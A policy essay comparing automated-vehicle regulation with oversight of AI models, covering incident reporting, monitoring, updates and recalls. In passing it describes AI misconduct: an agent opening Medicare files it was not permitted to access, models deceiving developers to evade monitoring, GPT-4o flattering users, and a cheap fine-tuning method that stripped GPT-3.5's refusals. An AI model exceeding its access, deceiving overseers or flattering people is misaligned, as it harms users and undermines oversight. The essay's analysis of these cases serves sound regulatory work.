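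Too few people are qualified to do the assessing. In *The UN GTR for ADS*, the vehicle security company Autocrypt expects assessment to depend on skills such as auditing processes, judging simulations and evaluating safety cases, and few engineers have all of them. In the resident-examiner story, twelve AI companies with four new models a year, each tested in five fields before internal use and again before release, would need 480 evaluations a year. A team that spends 30 days on each can do about 12 a year, so the government would need 40 specialist teams as well as the residents, and would have to compete for them with companies that pay far more. Limiting the duty to models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors would reduce the load, but someone would first have to establish which models those are.

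Delay also harms people who would have benefited from the model. London and Danks accept a similar harm from delaying automated cars because, they argue, consumers cannot judge the risk themselves. A 30-day limit keeps the delay short, but its effect depends on what happens if the assessors have not finished by then. Until 1962, American law allowed a new drug onto the market 60 days after the application unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide for the FDA, could hold it back only by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete. After the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, Congress required the FDA to approve a new drug before it could be sold. An AI licence that allowed automatic release after 30 days would repeat the earlier design, and a developer could benefit from submitting a model that is slow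 to test.

The last objection is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. London and Danks call this a natural worry about the regulator they propose, but they do not say how to prevent it. Scarce expertise increases the risk, since the regulator may have to rely on the industry's staff. The American aviation authority delegated much of the work of certifying the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation criticised the arrangement. Large developers might also welcome a licence that smaller rivals cannot afford.

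Voluntary testing is still open to capture, because an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill has even more reason not to offend it. Separating the resident examiners from the people who test the models, as in the story of the fictional company, helps a little. In the same story, the dispute over cyberattacks ends without the public hearing of it. A regulator could instead publish each findings letter once the developer has fixed the problem, so outsiders could see how often the examiners objected and how often they backed down.

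## Monitoring, reporting and updates after release

Some faults in a product appear only after release, once millions of people use it. Vehicle regulators therefore require manufacturers to keep collecting evidence for as long as the system is in use. The EU and two American states also require AI developers to report, though mostly after serious harm.

### What an automated vehicle records and reports

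The European Commission's 2022 regulation defines monitoring and reporting separately. Monitoring means gathering evidence of how safely the system performs on the road, from the manufacturer's own data and other sources. Reporting means passing on some of that evidence, so a manufacturer that monitors well will know about many small problems that it never has to report.

Under Regulation No. 185, much of the evidence comes from the vehicle's recorder, which must have an electronic interface and protect its data from manipulation, according to Sidley. An amendment to the global version, proposed in May 2026 and listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would have camera images cover the period from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 97 m in seven seconds, so the images should usually show how the situation developed.

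*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) lists the events that manufacturers must report: collisions, driving outside the operational design domain, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications. Manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. The draft guidance adds reporting templates and thresholds for what counts as critical, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

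Several of these events may cause no damage. If the motorway car from the earlier example keeps driving after rain turns to snow, the manufacturer has to report it even if the car arrives safely. The event matters because the monitor that should have detected the snow has failed, and it may fail again on a busier road.

Yearly data is useful for finding trends. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Safety Monitoring Framework*, a proposal for Britain, explains that trends in periodic reports can show the regulator where to investigate further. Crashes are too rare to show a trend quickly, so researchers look for leading indicators, such as near misses, that change before the number of crashes does.

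In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on such indicators to the UN drafting group, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The researchers used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from the American recordings of volunteers' driving that Olleja's team also used. They scored indicators by the probability that a randomly chosen crash rates as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832.

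Even a good indicator cannot predict individual crashes. Suppose a manufacturer sets an alarm that flags 80 per cent of the stretches of driving that end in a crash and 20 per cent of the others. If one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash, only one alarm in 25,000 is correct. Across a fleet, however, a sudden rise in the share of flagged stretches after a software update would be worth investigating long before the crash figures changed.

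In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* described the assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

### How findings return to the safety case

Reports are useful only if they lead to changes. Draft guidance listed on GlobalAutoRegs connects monitoring and reporting events with analysis, system updates and continuous improvement, all within the manufacturer's safety management system.

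In the earlier calculation of exposure, the manufacturer of the imaginary motorway system assumed one close cut-in every 100 hours. Cut-ins then contributed at most 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour to a total of 3 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose it then records one close cut-in every 20 hours in the first year after release. The bound for cut-ins rises to 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the total to 7 × 10⁻⁸, which is still below the Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ but leaves the manufacturer with less than half its original margin. To get back to the original bound, it would need 15 million clean simulated cut-ins instead of 3 million.

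When a new kind of event occurs, the manufacturer has to turn it into a scenario and test both the current software and the proposed repair on many versions of it. It also has to find out why the original search for scenarios missed the event, since the same gap may have hidden other events.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

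The software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was supposed to pull over. Moving out of traffic is usually the safer choice, but here it caused further harm. The Cruise car had not caused the first collision, and few engineers would have put this sequence of events on a list of scenarios.

The monitoring worked, because the car recorded the crash and Cruise's staff retrieved the video within hours. Cruise later commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. In those meetings, Cruise played or tried to play the video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging. It also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. The law firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators, and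 said managers had been preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision.

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one.

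The fines came later. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and a criminal fine of $500,000 after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums are tiny compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxis that December. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage. An authority that can withdraw permission to operate can therefore enforce honest reporting more effectively than one that can only impose fines of this size.

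In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. By the rule of three, covering that distance without such a crash would have ruled out only rates above about one in 1.7 million miles, so Cruise learned more about this fault from one well-recorded crash than it could have from millions of uneventful miles.

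The new UN rules do not yet fully cover what happened in San Francisco. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in July 2026 the drafters expanded the reporting guidance with the example of a vehicle that does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. They removed the provisions on where the vehicle stops and postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a collision. In September Britain listed open questions about what a vehicle must record and report after it has stopped. A recorder that stored only the first impact in San Francisco would have missed the dragging.

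### Reporting duties for AI developers

The EU AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice turns this into deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm counts as awareness.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers four kinds of "critical safety incident":

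- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

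Only the last of these covers an event that has not yet harmed anyone. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it largely follows California's definitions but sets a much shorter deadline. The table compares these rules with those for automated vehicles.

| Rule | What has to be reported | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Collisions, driving outside the ODD, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents, unauthorised modifications | Promptly for critical events | Follow-up within 30 days where required, and yearly data |
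| NHTSA's order | Crashes in which the automated system was active in the last 30 seconds | Within 5 days for the most serious crashes | Monthly reports of less serious crashes |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm that the model caused, or probably caused, directly or indirectly | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks until resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |
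| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No fixed deadline |
| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | No fixed deadline |

California also requires the largest developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is closer to the yearly data on vehicles, but it covers what the company thinks might happen rather than how often something has happened.

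NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, the current version of the American order on crash reports, requires a company to report a crash if its system was active shortly beforehand, whether or not the system was to blame. Under the EU Code, by contrast, a developer first has to judge whether its model led to the harm. Cruise had to report its crash even though another driver had started it. If Cruise had been allowed to leave out crashes it considered someone else's fault, the car's attempt to pull over might never have become known.

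### An agent in Australian Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it on 10 September.

Cruise knew what had happened within hours but did not tell the authorities everything. OpenAI took at least a month, and possibly three, to learn of its incident, then another 10 to 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out. If the incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, even a 10-day delay was twice the five-day limit. It is unclear whether it counted, because the Code is European and the files were Australian.

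California's law probably did not require OpenAI to report that its agent had opened files it had no right to see. The files were not model weights, and opening them was very far from a catastrophe that harms more than 50 people. A report would have been compulsory only if someone had died or been injured, or if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that increased catastrophic risk. Yet what the agent did is the counterpart of a car driving outside its operational design domain (ODD), which the UN rules treat as reportable even if the car hits nothing.

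All the AI deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that searches less carefully has more time to report. The EU Code partly makes up for this, because companies that sign it promise to look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, and to make it easier for users and companies that build on their models to report problems. Neither American state law sets a time by which a developer should have noticed an incident.

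A regulator could at least find out how companies learn of incidents. On the American crash-report form, published on OMB.report, companies state whether they first heard of a crash through a complaint, data sent by the car or a field report, and which versions of the hardware and software were in use. A similar form for AI could record the model's version, standing instructions and tools. If developers learned of most incidents from journalists or victims, the regulator would know that their monitoring was poor.

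### Deciding what counts as an event

A crash has physical signs, such as the force of the impact or an inflated airbag, so a computer can detect most crashes without judging who was at fault. Software can also detect many harmful acts by AI agents, such as trying to connect to an unapproved address, use a password nobody gave them, or delete files outside their folder. Developers could treat the limits on an agent's permissions as its ODD and report such events without waiting for harm.

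The number of events could be large, since an agent may try a forbidden connection only because a programmer mistyped an address. The UN guidance deals with this by setting thresholds. For agents, a regulator could ask for individual reports only when the agent got through a barrier, and for yearly totals of the attempts that barriers stopped. A sudden rise in these totals after an update would be an early sign that the new version is more likely to overstep its limits, even if every barrier had held.

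Harm from conversations is harder to count. If a chat assistant encourages someone's delusions over several weeks, no single message marks when the harm occurred. A developer can count replies that break its own rules, as OpenAI does in its simulations before release, but the result depends on the rules and on the model that does the counting, so two developers with the same product could report very different numbers.

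### Seeing events without reading private conversations

A car's recorder can keep a few seconds of video of a public street, while the record of an AI conversation may contain medical details, business secrets or a confession. Developers usually use another model to search conversations for signs of danger, and people read only some of those it flags.

False alarms limit this method. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages is dangerous, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of these while wrongly flagging one harmless message in a thousand. It would flag about 2,250 dangerous messages a day and 2.5 million harmless ones. If a reviewer can read 200 a day, checking them all would take about 12,500 reviewers, and nearly all the messages they read would be innocent people's private messages. Developers can reduce false alarms by looking for several suspicious messages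 from one account, but an attacker can spread messages across several accounts.

Some business customers pay the developer not to store their conversations, so the developer has nothing to search after an incident. The customers may have the records, but they may not know that a reporting duty exists.

A compromise closer to the vehicle recorder is possible for agents. The developer could keep a short record of the agent's actions, without the text of the conversation, and overwrite it unless one of the defined events occurs. The record might show when the agent opened a file and which password it used. This would often be enough to notice an intrusion, although investigators would probably still need the instructions to explain it. The seven-second interval used for cars would be too short, because an agent may follow a hidden instruction hours after reading it.

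### Tracing harm to a model

After a car crash, investigators know which vehicle was involved. Someone harmed by an AI system may not know which model the product used, or that it used one. A product may also send easy and hard questions to different models.

In October 2026 Britain and its approval authority, the VCA, published a paper on whether authorities could approve an automated driving system separately from the vehicle, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This would divide responsibility between the supplier and the vehicle's manufacturer and avoid repeated assessments. The paper also listed drawbacks, including that one side might withhold information and that it is unclear who is legally responsible. An AI developer and a company that builds on its model are in the same position. The developer can see the model's inputs and answers, but only the other company knows what its product did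 with the answers.

Even if the model is known, its part in the harm may be disputed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide after finding his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. The parents, rather than any monitoring system, brought the case to public attention.

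A rule like NHTSA's, under which involvement alone triggers a report, would not work for chat assistants. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If three in every thousand die in a year, that is 2.4 million deaths, nearly all unrelated to the chatbot. The rule is more practical for agents. If an agent had access to a computer system within, say, a day before the system was damaged, the developer could report the event and leave investigators to determine the cause.

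### Counting uses to get a rate

An incident count means little without the amount of use. Suppose a developer reports 10 incidents one year and 20 the next. The incident rate has doubled if use stayed the same, but it has fallen by a third if use tripled.

Even for vehicles, American crash reports do not include the distance each company's fleet has driven, so NHTSA warns against using the totals to compare companies. Companies tend to publish fleet size and mileage only when the figures are favorable, but Cruise had to report both as part of its settlement.

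For AI, it is also unclear which unit incident rates should use. Suppose a coding agent works in two-hour sessions, takes 500 actions in each, and causes one incident in 1,000 sessions. That is one incident in 2,000 hours or 500,000 actions. A new version that did the same work in twice as many smaller actions would have half the incident rate per action without being any safer. Incidents per completed task would be a fairer measure, although tasks vary in length and in how much damage an agent can do.

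Better monitoring also raises the reported incident rate. If a developer catches 20 per cent of incidents this year and 60 per cent next year, its reports triple even if the actual number of incidents stays the same. A regulator that punished every rise would discourage developers from looking for incidents. It could instead give more weight to incidents that outsiders find first.

### Updates to cars and models

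Monitoring data describes the version in use when it was collected, and both cars and models change frequently. UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing vehicle software updates. Before each update, they must determine whether the change affects anything covered by an approval. If it does, they go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. The Commission's 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to give the approved software an identification number so that inspectors can check which version is installed.

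Sandhu and colleagues explain that the new global rules also assume a car does not change how it drives by learning on the road. Every car with the same software version should therefore have the same abilities. But many chat assistants store facts about each user and use them in later answers. Although the model's weights stay the same, two users may get very different advice after a year of conversations.

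Frequent updates weaken statistical evidence. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles that each run ten hours a day collects about 450,000 hours in a month. If the manufacturer releases new software every month and treats each version as a new system, a month without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 67 times the European figure. The manufacturer therefore has to argue that evidence from the old version still applies, usually by showing that the change is small and repeating the earlier tests.

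That argument is weaker for neural networks. An engineer who changes the code for parking can often show that the code for motorways is untouched, but retraining a single model that does everything may change any of its behaviour. Experts have listed updates, their thresholds and these end-to-end systems as work for the next phase of the UN rules, due by January 2029. In October, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the Netherlands suggested that authorities approve the manufacturer's AI management system, which would cover data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. Authorities would not have to re-approve each update to a model. This would save time, but they would rely on the manufacturer's judgement for each new version.

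AI developers already work much like this, but without an authority that approves the system. The EU Code requires a company to update its risk report when it has reason to believe that its earlier justification no longer holds, for example because of further training or new tools. If the company makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must usually update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, except for models that are "similarly safe or safer". The Code lets the company decide when a change is large enough to require an update.

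A small update to a model can have large effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began to flatter users and agree with almost anything. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after its release. It later said that automated tests and a trial with some users had looked good, but a few expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off. None of the checks before release measured flattery. OpenAI then added one that did, much as a vehicle manufacturer would add a missing scenario to its tests.

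A developer can also change a product's behaviour without touching the model. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts for about 16 hours. xAI blamed a change to code that fed instructions to the bot and was separate from the underlying language model. A procedure that applied only to new weights would have missed this update, but the rule for cars would have covered it because that rule applies to changes that affect approved behaviour.

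Changes made by other companies are harder to control. Under guidelines from 2025, the Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold can miss small changes that are dangerous. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents.

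### Recalls, withdrawn models and open weights

Vehicle recalls used to require owners to take their cars to a garage, and many never did. Software faults no longer require a garage visit. Cruise owned all 950 of its recalled vehicles and could update them itself. The new global rules go further and require remote termination, according to Sandhu and colleagues. Someone outside the vehicle can switch off the automated driving system, which must then stay off until it is authorised to restart.

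A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it even more easily. It can switch every user to an earlier version within hours, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It can also restrict a single tool while the rest of the product keeps working.

Withdrawing a model may still cause harm. A hospital's booking system that relies on the model may stop working, whereas a car with a steering wheel remains usable when its automation is off. People also get used to particular models. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company soon restored the old model for paying customers. A developer that expects such reactions may hesitate to withdraw a faulty version. It could reduce the disruption by keeping an earlier, well-tested version ready.

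Switching off a model also doesn't remove the work it has already produced. If it wrote insecure code for three months, that code keeps running in customers' products. A complete recall would require the developer to tell those customers which version they had used and what to check. The developer can do this only if it has kept records, which again conflicts with promises not to store conversations.

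Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the model. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its model LLaMA, and about a week later someone put the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people who had downloaded the model continued to share it. A developer can still publish a corrected version and a warning. Honest users will probably switch, but people who want to exploit the fault have reason to keep the old version.

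Some control remains when a model is too large to run on an ordinary computer. Many people use such models through companies that rent out computing power, and those companies could remove a faulty version or filter its answers. An attacker could still rent machines and install a private copy. The hosting companies could also report how much people use the model, which would give a partial rate. The developer usually knows only how often people downloaded the files.

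Open weights help investigators after an incident because anyone can run the same version with the same inputs and look for the cause. But outsiders can no longer examine a hosted model once its developer has withdrawn it. A regulator could remove much of this disadvantage by requiring developers to preserve withdrawn versions, with their instructions and settings, until the investigation is over.
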